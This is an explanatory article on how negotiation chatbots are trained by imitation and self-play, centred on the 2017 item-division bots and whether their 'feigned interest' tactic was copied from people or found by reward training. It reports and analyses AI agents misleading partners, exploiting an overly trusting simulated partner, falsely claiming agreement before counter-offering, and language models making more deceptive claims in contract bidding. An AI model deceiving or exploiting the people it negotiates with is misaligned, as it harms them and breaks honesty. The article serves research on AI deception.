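# Learning goal-directed dialogue from human transcripts and self-play

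## The task, the training methods and the question of where deception comes from

Goal-directed dialogue is conversation that aims at an outcome someone can score, such as a division of goods or an agreed price. Chatbots often learn it in two stages. They first imitate transcripts of people talking toward the goal. Then they practise, often against copies of themselves, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. These systems range from small negotiation bots in 2017 to current language models that haggle and book meetings for users. They also include Cicero, which Meta built to play the alliance-making board game Diplomacy. Several of these systems have produced messages that mislead the other side. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour came from the people in the transcripts or from the pursuit of reward.

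Much of the evidence comes from one small game. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people playing the game and used them to train the first of the negotiation bots. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues still train on the game, alongside five newer bargaining and scheduling tasks.

### One round of the item-division game

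Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player also has a private list of item values, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Every type of item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. They then negotiate by typing freely to each other. Once one of them signals that they have a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Each player scores the value of the items they receive if the entries match, and both score zero if the entries conflict. After ten turns the players may also give up, which scores zero for both.

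Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator* reproduces one complete round between two people, who must divide three books, one hat and two balls. Player A values the hat at 8, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. Player B values the hat at 3, each ball at 2 and each book at 1. Player A opens with "i love basketball and reading". Player B refuses and asks for the hat and the balls, then says one ball and one book would also do. Player A then asks for only the hat and offers Player B the rest, and Player B accepts.

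Player A scores 8 and Player B scores 7. This deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning neither player could score more without the other scoring less. Giving Player B the hat and Player A the rest would have earned them 3 and 2, respectively. Players can therefore gain a lot by finding out what the other wants, and can also gain something by hiding what they want themselves.

The opening line is odd because Player A claims to love reading, although books are worth nothing on Player A's list. Player A also does not mention the hat until Player B has made a bid. This could be feigned interest, which means asking for something one does not value in order to concede it later. It could equally be small talk from a crowd worker earning 15 cents a conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximum score.

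### Imitation, reward and the simulated partner

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what people said or did in recorded examples. In this game, the model reads one player's value list and the conversation so far, then assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word the person wrote. After enough examples, the model produces plausible English about hats and books and can also fill in the final division of the items.

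Imitation training does not use the points negotiators earn. A perfect imitator would bargain as well as the people in the data, who averaged 6 points out of 10, and would repeat their mistakes. Lewis and colleagues found their imitation-trained models fluent but "overly willing to compromise". Their explanation is that there are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to word a counter-offer. An acceptance therefore tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer, even when the counter-offer would earn more.

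Far larger models have a related weakness. Hua and colleagues report that leading commercial models routinely give up contested positions after little resistance, and attribute this to the later training that makes assistants open and agreeable. This fault differs from the one in the 2017 bots, but the user loses out in both cases. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise describes language models as naive bargainers until reward training changes them.

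Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when a high score followed them. The model completes a whole conversation and receives its score at the end. Training then adjusts the probability of each word the model produced. The simplest version scales this adjustment by *r* − *μ*, where *r* is the conversation's score and *μ* is the average score so far. Words from a better-than-average conversation become more probable and words from a worse one less so. Imitation strengthens what people wrote, whereas this method adjusts only what the model has tried, so it cannot reward a good tactic the model never produces.

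Training takes thousands of conversations, and hiring people for them is slow and costly, so a model stands in for the human partner. In self-play, this simulated partner is a copy of the agent, either frozen or still learning. It can also be a separate model, such as the language-model seller that the buyer faces in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Either way, the agent learns what works on the simulated partner, which does not always work on people. Lewis and colleagues saw people walk away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn bot, a reaction their simulated partner did not capture well.

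Reward alone also gives an agent no reason to speak English. The score depends on the final division, so the two copies can use any code that leads them both to the same good division. If a string of nonsense reliably leads to a high score, training reinforces it as readily as a polite sentence. The result is language drift, in which an agent's messages gradually depart from ordinary human usage during reward training. Lewis and colleagues saw this when they let both copies learn, so they froze one. Keeping the messages in English requires something besides the score, such as a partner that responds only to English or further imitation training.

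### What counts as deception

Suppose Player A wants Player B to believe that books and balls are the prize. The table lists four ways Player A could try to do this and how different definitions treat each, assuming that Player B is misled and Player A benefits.

| What Player A does | A lie? | Deception, if intent is necessary? | Deception, if only effects matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "The books are worth 3 points each to me" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
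| Says "The balls are worth points to me", which is true, to suggest that they matter most | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never mentions the hat | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Says "Give me the books" | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns of answers follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional view, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to someone with the intention that they believe it. Commands and silence are not statements, so they cannot be lies. To deceive, on the same view, is to intentionally cause a false belief while knowing or believing it to be false. This can be done by any means, including a true sentence, but it has to succeed, so a lie that Player B ignores is still a lie but does not deceive.

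Some philosophers count omission as deception when it keeps a person from a true belief, while others answer that ignorance is different from error. If Player B hears nothing about the hat, they may have no opinion on what it is worth to Player A. Demands are also hard to classify. "I want the books" and "Give me the books" are the same move in this game, but they would be treated differently in a count of lies because only the first is grammatically a statement about the speaker's wishes.

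Philosophers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Many say it does, but some allow that a person can deceive by accident. Writers on AI have mostly tried to define deception without it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and states that the system need not have literal beliefs or goals. This definition is broad, since imitating text counts as such an outcome. A later survey with the same main title (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the study of animal signals. It counts a message as deceptive if the message leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender or could do so. This definition does not require intent, but it still depends on what the sender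 believes, which is hard to establish for a language model. The item-division game largely avoids this difficulty because the agent's values for the items are given in its input.

Studies do not always measure deception as they define it. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, define it as intentional misleading, but their headline rate is the share of sessions in which an auditing model finds at least one falsehood. This measure can miss statements that are true but misleading. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead estimate how far the listener's beliefs end up from the facts. They found that this agreed better with human judgments of deception than counting false statements did, but the result depends on who is listening.

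The working definition of deception here is causing a false belief in a listener in order to gain by it. For a machine, "in order to" needs an observable meaning, and Chen and colleagues offer one: the message becomes more likely the more it benefits the model, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the listener believes and does. A model that merely repeats a crowd worker's ploy is then a borderline case, because the worker had a purpose but the model may have only the habit.

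### Three accounts and four tests

Under the copying account, agents learn to deceive by imitating deception in human transcripts. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in an interview quoted by Park and colleagues that a much smarter AI would be "very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from us". This explanation is plausible for models trained on large amounts of propaganda and advertising, but less so for the 2017 bots, because Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as "generally honest".

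Lewis and colleagues favoured the discovery account, in which reward leads an agent to deceive even though nobody demonstrated deception. They wrote that the bots learned to mislead by pursuing points, though nobody had designed them to.

The selection account lies between these. Human data supplies the moves, such as asking for an item, conceding it and closing the deal, and reward training reinforces the combinations that score well. Chen and colleagues come close to this account when they describe imitated data and badly specified rewards as together forming the seed of deceptive strategies. The nearest thing to a demonstration is about hard bargaining, not deception. When Hua and colleagues applied reward training directly to a small language model haggling over Craigslist listings, the model failed to improve because it hardly ever tried a low opening offer. Reward training worked after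 they first trained the model on examples distilled from another model, and its average score, the share of the bargaining range it captured, rose from 0.32 to 0.58. In the item-division game, the same base model needed no such preparation, presumably because it already made the relevant moves occasionally. Because the distilled examples did not come directly from people, the parallel with human transcripts is loose.

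Four tests help to tell the accounts apart, and none of them settles the matter alone.

The human-data test checks whether people in the training examples already show the behaviour. If they do, the agent may have copied them, but it may also have learned the behaviour another way. One round about basketball and reading shows that something resembling feigned interest occurs in the data, but not how often. Showing that the behaviour never occurs in the data would be stronger evidence about its origin, but this is hard to do with thousands of conversations and infeasible for a model trained on much of the web.

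Another approach is to train agents without human data. If they still learn to mislead, then copying is not necessary and the incentives of the task can be enough. That would not prove that an agent trained on human data learned to mislead in the same way, because starting from English gives it easier ways to learn.

The added-reward test keeps the data fixed and compares the same model before and after reward training. A rise in deception suggests that reward is a cause. The rise looks like discovery if the model never used the tactic before reward training, and like selection if it used the tactic rarely. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test with language models bidding for contracts. Each model reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions, with no change to its weights. With deception permitted, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made deceptive claims more often.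 But the models were revising a written strategy rather than undergoing reinforcement learning, and the starting rate was already very high. In single-proposal bids where the instructions did not mention deception, 84% to 94% of sessions contained a falsehood.

Finally, one can change the partner. A trick that works only on a gullible simulated partner may just exploit a flaw in the simulation, and it may fail on people. Current studies run this risk. Abdulhai and colleagues model the beliefs of a listener assumed to take nearly everything the speaker states as true, and in the bidding experiments the client choosing the winner is itself a language model. The partner also complicates the discovery account. In the 2017 work, the partner was a model trained to imitate those same, generally honest people. An agent that discovers that misleading this partner earns reward may be relying on trust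 that the partner copied from them.

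## How the 2017 negotiation bots were trained and how they performed

The 2017 bots belong to an earlier generation of language technology. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research laboratory built them from small networks trained only on the conversations about books, hats and balls. The network that produced the words summarized the conversation so far in just 128 numbers. Several later studies reused the training scheme, and most of them had the same trouble with the simulated partner.

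### Two training examples from each conversation

The 5,808 conversations covered 2,236 scenarios, each made up of a pool of items and two private value lists. The crowd workers reached a deal in 80.1% of the conversations. Conversations averaged 6.6 turns, with an average of 7.6 words per turn. Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 scenarios for testing, so the bots were tested on combinations of items and values that were not in the training data.

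Each conversation yielded two training examples, one from each player's side. In the round between Player A and Player B, Player A's example opens with the count and value of each item type: 3 and 0 for the books, 1 and 8 for the hat, and 2 and 1 for the balls. The conversation follows, with a marker before each turn showing whether Player A wrote or read it. Six numbers at the end record the division, which gave the hat to Player A and everything else to Player B. Player B's example contains the same conversation, but it opens with Player B's values, and the markers and the two halves of the division are swapped.

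Neither example contains the other player's values, so the network has to predict the other side's replies without them.

### A network that predicts both speakers

The network is made of four gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. One GRU summarizes the six opening numbers. Another goes through the conversation word by word, using the previous word and that summary to assign a probability to every possible next word. The remaining two read the finished conversation, one forwards and one backwards, which helps the network identify the parts that matter for the final division.

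The network predicts each of the six numbers in the division separately, so the two players' shares may not add up to the items available. The program therefore compares all the divisions that give every item to exactly one player and picks the most probable. Three books, one hat and two balls can be divided in only 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways.

Imitation training minimises a loss with two parts:

*L* = − Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier words, *g*) − *α* Σ log *p*(*o*ⱼ | whole conversation, *g*)

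Here *g* stands for the six opening numbers, *x*ₜ for the word at position *t* and *o*ⱼ for one of the six numbers in the division. Each term penalizes the network for giving a low probability to what the people actually did. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the right word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Lewis and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, so a bad guess about the division carries half the penalty of an equally bad guess about a word. They did not train on divisions where the two workers had entered conflicting answers.

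The first sum runs over both players' words, so the network learns to produce both sides of a conversation, although a chatbot only needs to produce its own. The network can therefore stand in for the human partner, and both methods for improving on imitation depend on this ability.

The trained bot chooses each word at random, in proportion to the square of the word's probability. If "deal" is twice as probable as "no", the bot picks it four times as often. This makes its sentences more predictable, and it probably also made an already agreeable bot a little quicker to agree. When imitation-trained copies talked to each other, 76% of their messages repeated messages in the training data word for word.

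### Reward training against a frozen partner

For the reward stage, Lewis and colleagues had one copy of the imitation-trained network learn by negotiating with the frozen one. Each word the learner produces gets an amount of credit, which sets how far training raises or lowers its probability:

*R*(*x*ₜ) = *γ*^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

The term *r* − *μ* is the score minus the running average of earlier scores, as before. *T* is the length of the conversation, and *γ* is a discount of 0.95, which shrinks the credit for earlier words. Suppose the average so far is 5 and the learner closes a deal worth 8. Words at the end get a credit of nearly 3. A word fifty places earlier, at about the start of a typical conversation, gets 0.95⁵⁰ × 3, or roughly 0.2. If the negotiation fails, *r* is zero and every word gets negative credit.

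The learning rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It is crude because it does not identify which words produced the score. A "thank you" just before the end gets more credit than the demand that won the hat, and such errors average out only over many conversations. The discount also makes training shape closing moves much more strongly than opening ones.

The learner trained over 4,086 simulated conversations. It received one imitation update on human examples after every four reward updates, to keep the messages close to ordinary English. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk about the project, Lewis describes reward training as sensitive to its settings and the resulting bot as a "much more aggressive negotiator".

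### Planning by rollouts

Dialogue rollouts change how the bot chooses its messages without retraining the network. The bot first generates ten candidate messages. For each one, the network simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both speakers' lines, and calculates what the final division would be worth. The bot then sends the candidate with the highest average value. Lewis and colleagues took the idea from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo.

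Lewis gives an example in which the partner offers the bot one book and wants everything else. The bot can accept, which is worth 2 points, or refuse and demand all three hats. It scores 9 points in one simulated ending, where the partner gives in, and 6 in another, where the partner offers two hats. Refusing is worth 7.5 points on average, so the bot refuses, although a bot trained only to imitate people would lean towards accepting.

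The value of a candidate message *u* is the average over its imagined endings of *r*(*o*) × *p*(*o* | conversation), where *o* is the most probable division. The formula includes the probability because the two sides may enter different divisions after a muddled conversation, in which case both score zero. As the paper describes the procedure, *o* always hands out every item, so the planner can simulate long haggling but never an ending in which the partner gets annoyed and leaves.

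### Scores against the imitation model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four systems on the held-out scenarios, first against the imitation model and then against crowd workers. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few workers seemed to notice that they were talking to a bot. Each pair of scores in the table gives the bot's average first and its partner's second. The averages count failed negotiations as zero, except in columns that cover only agreed deals.

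| System | Score against imitation model | Agreement | Score against people | Score against people, agreed deals only | Agreement | Pareto-optimal share of deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 – 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 – 5.8 | 6.2 – 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reward training | 7.1 – 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 – 5.0 | 6.4 – 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 – 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 – 5.4 | 7.1 – 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
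| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 – 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 – 4.2 | 8.0 – 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Against the imitation model, reward training raises the bot's average score from 5.4 to 7.1, rollouts raise it to 7.3, and the two together raise it to 8.3. With reward training, the bot gains 1.7 points and its partner loses 1.3, so much of the improvement is taken from the partner. With rollouts, the bot gains 1.9 points and the partner loses only 0.4, so most of the improvement comes from finding deals with a higher combined score.

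Against people, only the system with rollouts and no reward training had a higher average score than the imitation model, with 5.2 against 4.7. Reward training alone scored 4.3. The combined system scored 4.6, but it was the only one of the four to outscore its human partners, who averaged 4.2. The table gives no margins of error, so the 0.1 gap between the combined system and the imitation model means little, but none of the differences is close to the jump to 8.3.

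The rate of agreement explains most of this. When the combined system closed a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. But it closed only 57.2% of its negotiations, and at 8.0 points a deal, it would have needed to close 65% to match the rollout system's overall score.

Lewis and colleagues read the results more favourably, claiming in their introduction that reward-trained agents outperformed their imitation-trained counterparts in negotiations with people. By average score, this is wrong for both reward-trained systems. It holds if only agreed deals are counted, and also on the measure in Lewis's slides, the bot's score minus its partner's. On that measure the four systems get −1.1, −0.7, −0.2 and +0.4. But it treats a failed negotiation, in which both sides score zero, as a draw, so it doesn't penalise a bot for driving people away.

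In Facebook's announcement, Lewis and colleagues wrote that their best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators" because it got better deals about as often as worse ones. That is a fair comparison with the people it negotiated against. But the workers in the original data averaged 6.0 points with each other, and neither side averaged close to that when the combined system negotiated with a person.

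### Why the gains did not carry over

As the bots became tougher, their rate of agreement with the imitation model rose from 87.9% to 94.4%, while their rate of agreement with people fell from 76.5% to 57.2%. Stubbornness helped the bots when they negotiated with the imitation model, which was frozen, but people punished it, usually by leaving with nothing.

Lewis and colleagues noticed that the bots trained or steered by reward tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. In a real negotiation shown in Lewis's slides, the bot sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while the person offers the hat and the book, then asks for the book and at least two balls, then asks whether the other side is reading the messages, and finally gives up. Negotiations between the combined system and a person averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model.

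He, Chen and colleagues (2018) found the same problem independently in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They ran the published 2017 code on the same game, but without rollouts and without the imitation updates during reward training. Their reward-trained bot averaged 2.9 points to its human partners' 1.8 and reached a deal in only 33% of its negotiations. The imitation bot averaged 4.7 points to its partners' 5.0 and reached a deal in 70%. The reward-trained bot had mostly learned to pick an offer and repeat one sentence until the other side gave in.

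The decline in the bot's English was probably not the only reason people left. He and colleagues also built a version in which reward training chooses only the type of move, such as proposing a particular split, and a separate component fetches a suitable sentence that a person once wrote. Workers rated this bot as clearly more human-like (2.8 out of 5, against 1.7), yet it still closed only 38% of its negotiations because it made no compromises. He and colleagues explain that the imitation model often agrees after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed with a partner who never compromises. They had set the reward for a failed negotiation to −1, but this penalty did little, presumably because the frozen partner so rarely let a negotiation fail.

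The partner probably gives in easily for two reasons. Four out of five conversations in its training data end in agreement, so it had few refusals to copy. It also never saw anything like the bot in training. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) point out that a learner exploring new tactics soon makes moves that a partner trained on a fixed dataset has never seen and cannot answer sensibly. Crowd workers seldom repeat the same unfair proposal to each other, so the data has few examples of how people respond when someone does.

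Some of the 2017 failures may have been clerical errors. A later study of the same game found conflicting entries in nearly 30% of conversations, mostly because the bot or the person made a mistake. Such mistakes could account for part of the gap between the 57.2% agreement rate and full agreement. They would not obviously explain why the tougher bots did worse with people and better with the imitation model.

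Gains made against a simulated partner can, however, carry over to real people. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) tuned a word-by-word network like the original one much more carefully and ran 1,415 conversations in which people faced either a bot or another person. Against people, the imitation version scored 5.30, reward training raised this to 6.01, and rollouts raised it to 6.99, slightly above the 6.64 that people scored. It is hard to say what changed, because the results with people do not include agreement rates. If reward training is as sensitive to its settings as Lewis describes, the original system may have had worse ones. Bots trained roughly like the original ones still repeated a message in 12% of conversations, compared with 1% for a new design that used reward training only for choosing what to say.

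### Opening with "I agree" before a counter-offer

The combined system also had a frustrating habit of beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposing something different from what the other side had offered. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, one side offers two hats, and the other replies that this is a deal and that it therefore gets three hats.

Lewis and colleagues trace the habit to the human data. Messages that start with "I agree" usually come at the end of a conversation, and the other person rarely keeps negotiating after them, so a network trained on this data learns that such messages tend to end the negotiation. When the bot simulates replies to "I agree, so I get three hats", the simulated partner mostly accepts, and the bot gives the message a high score. People had accepted because the message restated terms already agreed, but the network learned to link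 the wording to acceptance whether or not the terms had been agreed.

Yarats and Lewis later found the behaviour only in models that used rollouts. This fits the explanation well, since rollouts select messages by their predicted effect on the partner. It also narrows the explanation slightly, because the original account attributed the behaviour to reward training as well. The tactic worked against the models and irritated people, much like the repeated demands. Whether this tactic and the bots' feigned interest in worthless items amount to learned deception, as the 2017 paper claimed, depends on what the transcripts contain.

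### Attempts to repair the partner

Kwon and colleagues tried to teach the partner as training went on. Their agents play the item-division game with five types of move (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of free text. Whenever the learner makes a move to which the partner's model assigns a very low probability, an expert takes over the partner's side and finishes the negotiation, and the partner then retrains on the result. The partner can therefore learn to refuse or end the talks when the learner starts badgering, so that badgering no longer works.

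For comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained one agent by reward alone and others by mixing reward and imitation updates. Reward alone produced aggressive agents. The mixture produced agents that gave away too much, because the imitation updates kept restoring the agreeable habits in the data. In a test with 101 people, the agent with the improving partner reached Pareto-optimal deals more often than the reward-only agent and did better for itself than the mixed one. The expert in these experiments was an imitation model, not a person. It was trained on the full 2017 dataset, while the agents started from a deliberately poor subset. Even this expert scored below its human partners, and Kwon and colleagues infer that people bargain harder than the dataset suggests.

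*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct follow-up to the 2017 scheme. The researchers reused the original network, data and most of the settings, but changed what the agent was rewarded for and whom it practised against. They describe the resulting agents as having different personalities, meaning only that their behaviour differed consistently.

A selfish agent's reward is its own score, as in 2017. A fair agent loses three quarters of a point for every point of difference between the two scores:

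*U* = *x*ᵢ − 0.75 × |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

where *x*ᵢ is the agent's score and *x*ⱼ its partner's. A deal of 8 to 7 is worth 7.25 to a fair agent, while a deal of 10 to 2 is worth only 4. The formula is a special case of a measure that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes.

Chawla and colleagues first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the usual frozen imitation model. They then froze these two agents and used them as practice partners for four more. Any practice conversation that reached 20 utterances counted as a failure and earned both sides zero points, so an agent with a stubborn partner would often get nothing unless it learned to give way. Each agent trained on nearly 16,000 conversations, about four times as many as in 2017, and then negotiated with roughly 100 people.

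| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | People or agent walked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

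The 2017 method trained a selfish agent against the imitation model, and about a fifth of that agent's negotiations failed. Training a selfish agent against a fair one did not help, as one would expect, because a fair partner is even easier to exploit. Training it against another selfish agent halved the failure rate, to 9.7%, without any change to the reward. This is good evidence that the simulated partner caused the problem. Fair agents rarely failed whichever partner they trained against, so changing the reward also reduces failures.

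Chawla and colleagues call the selfish agent with the selfish partner superior to the other variants, which somewhat overstates their results. The six agents' own scores did not differ significantly, but their failure rates and the scores of the people negotiating with them did. People scored highest against the selfish agent with the selfish partner. Among completed deals, the selfish agents as a group earned more than the fair ones (6.79 against 6.28), but their failed negotiations cancelled out that advantage.

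They also say the agent found creative solutions that help both sides. In their example, the person values only the single book and scores 10, while the agent gets the ball and two of the three hats and scores 7. That is a good deal for both, but the person also got the third hat, which was worth nothing to them and would have raised the agent's score to 8.

These scores are not directly comparable with the 2017 ones. The study found conflicting entries in nearly 30% of conversations and corrected them by hand where the intended deal was clear, whereas the 2017 rules would have given both sides zero. The six agents can still be compared with one another, since the same correction applied to all of them.

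### The simulated partner in current systems

Language-model assistants are now routinely trained and tested against a simulated partner, usually another language model instructed to play a user. These simulated users are still too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The simulated customers gave all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, which inflated the assistants' success rates. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

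The effect on training looks much like it did in 2017. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The assistant that practised with a role-playing language model earned higher rewards in training, but in a study with 283 people it won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant that practised with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

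This seems to reverse the 2017 result, in which the partner trained on human data was the weak one. The difference is probably due to the kind of data used. Suh and colleagues used messages that people had sent to chatbots, so their simulator had examples of how people react to a machine, while the 2017 partner was trained only on people bargaining with each other. Human data doesn't guarantee realism either. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B, a simulator built with the method that Suh and colleagues followed, scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to real customers, while the best general-purpose model scored 76. The studies used different tasks and models of different sizes, and the most humanlike partner may not always be the most useful one to practise with.

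## What human and bot transcripts show about feigned interest

The claim that the 2017 bots learned to deceive rests on one printed conversation and a remark that there were many more like it. Lewis and colleagues printed both players' values next to the messages, so readers can compare what each player asked for with what the items were worth to that player.

### The conversation behind the claim

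The bot in the example is the combined system, with reward training and rollouts. It is dividing four books, two hats and one ball with a crowd worker. Each hat is worth 5 points to the bot, and the books and ball are worth nothing. The worker values each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The bot opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else". The worker refuses, writing that "the ball is not going to give me anything". The bot then asks for just the hats and offers the worker the rest, and the worker accepts. The bot scores 10 and the worker 6.

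Lewis and colleagues read the opening as feigned interest in the books, which let the bot appear to compromise when it gave them up. The messages fit this reading about as well as they fit others.

The bot's opening is an offer, not a statement about what the books are worth, so nothing in it is false. It could still mislead, because players of this game have to infer values from demands. Lewis and colleagues describe the inference in Facebook's announcement: "you say you want the ball, so you must value it highly". A worker who reasoned like this would have concluded that the bot valued the books. But people also discount what they hear in a negotiation. The 2021 ethics paper *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* gives the example of a car dealer's "lowest" price, which American buyers treat as an opening offer, so a false one deceives nobody. The worker's reply is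 about the ball and doesn't mention the books, so it doesn't show whether the worker thought the bot valued them.

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues use "paltering" to mean misleading someone with true statements. The bot's offer is probably closest to this, although strictly speaking it asserts nothing.

The worker made the only literally false statement in the conversation, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. They may have meant that the ball alone was a poor trade, misread their list, or been bluffing. An auditor who counted falsehoods would judge the worker deceptive and the bot honest.

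The bot may also have gained nothing by asking for the books. The worker accepted its second message, in which the bot accurately stated what it wanted, and might have accepted the same message as an opening. Only the hats affect the bot's score, so there are three outcomes to compare. If the bot gets both hats, it can score 10 and the worker 6. If it gets one, the scores can be 5 and 8, and if it gets none, 0 and 10. The actual deal, in which the bot got both hats, has the highest combined score and the highest score for the worse-off player. A fair-minded worker who had seen both lists could easily have agreed to it. A worker who wanted the scores to be as close as possible would have held out for a hat, which narrows the gap from 4 points to 3.

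The demand may have a simpler explanation. Any deal that includes both hats is worth 10 points to the bot, whether or not it also gets four worthless books. Asking for the hats alone would therefore have a higher expected score only if the simulated partner refused the larger demand more often, and that partner gave in to nearly everything. The planner's estimates are also noisy. Each is an average of five simulated endings, and if an ending is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5 points, that average is typically off by about a point. Chance would often decide between two openings that are almost equally good. On this account, the bot asked for the books because doing so didn't lower its expected score, and it could later give them up without losing points.

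*AI Deception* describes the case as a deceptive plan to feign interest first and pretend to compromise later. The planner does simulate the bot's own later messages, so a simulated concession can raise the estimated value of an opening message. But the program keeps only the message with the highest estimated value and discards the simulated endings. It generates ten new candidates at the next turn, so it does not carry a plan from the demand to the concession.

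A second example, headed "Models apparently deliberately deceptive" in the slides by Lewis, is better evidence for the claim. On the most natural reading, the ball is worth all 10 points to the bot, which opens by asking for the book and three hats. The other side asks for the ball and two hats. The bot replies that this would work, then takes the ball and one hat. Indifference cannot explain this opening, because the bot would have scored zero if the other side had agreed. A mistake could explain it, though. The last message is confused in the same way as the false agreements described earlier, since the bot accepts a proposal and then claims the item the other side had just asked for.

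Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but do not give a count. They also do not report how often the imitation model or the crowd workers feigned interest.

### Rival accounts of where the tactic came from

In the paper, the bots learned to deceive "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals". Co-author Dhruv Batra said in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* that no human had programmed the behaviour and that the researchers had no annotations for such strategies, which "just emerged" as the bots tried things out on each other.

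These facts rule out the possibility that the engineers put the tactic in, but the model could still have copied it from people. An imitation model can pick up a habit without annotations. If people ask for books that are worth nothing to them, a network trained on their conversations can learn to do the same.

Facebook's announcement leaves unclear whether the bot learned to feign interest from people or discovered the tactic itself. Lewis and colleagues call feigned interest "an effective negotiating tactic that people use regularly", then write in the next sentence that the bot discovered it. If people do use it regularly, one would expect to find it somewhere in the 5,808 human conversations gathered to train or test the bot.

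Quartz reported more cautiously, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie To Get What It Wants*, that Facebook was not sure whether the system had learned the trick from the human hagglers or found it by accident, but that training rewarded it either way. This explanation is close to the selection account and stays within the evidence.

The best argument against the view that the bots copied feigned interest from people is the remark by Lewis and colleagues that people in the data were "generally honest". They were explaining why the imitation model would give a deceptive message a low probability even where it would earn a high reward. But they report no measurement of honesty, and "generally" allows for exceptions. A reader looking for dishonesty could also overlook a crowd worker's request for a ball that is worthless to them, because the request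 is not a lie.

Later writers have used the example to support opposite conclusions. *AI Deception* presents the tactic as something the system learned to gain an advantage. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* presents it as deception that agents learned from human negotiators, but also quotes the passage about the lack of explicit human design. Neither paper adds evidence about where the tactic came from.

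### Choosing among ten human-like messages

Lewis says in the slides that a model can go beyond human strategies if it plans, but not if it only imitates. The distinction is less clear-cut for this planner, because all ten of its candidate messages come from a network trained on human dialogue, and reward only determines which of them the bot sends.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network would feign interest in 2% of its opening messages. Nobody has reported the real figure. The chance that none of ten candidates uses the tactic is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the planner has at least one such message to choose from in the other 18% of openings. If it always chose that message, the tactic would appear in about 18% of openings instead of 2%, and could easily look like a new strategy to a researcher reading the transcripts.

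When planning chooses among ten candidate messages, it can make a tactic at most ten times as common as it is in the underlying network. A tactic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still appear in at most about 1 in 1,000 turns. So if the system that used rollouts alone often feigned interest, the imitation model must already have produced such messages fairly often.

That would not prove that people had feigned interest. The network might ask for worthless books by mistake, because it had learned how people phrase demands better than it had learned to match demands to its own values. Many of the crowd workers had value lists that made the books worth asking for. The network would then have learned the wording from honest requests, and the deception would come from a mistake that the planner selected because it was useful. That would not clearly count as either copying or discovery.

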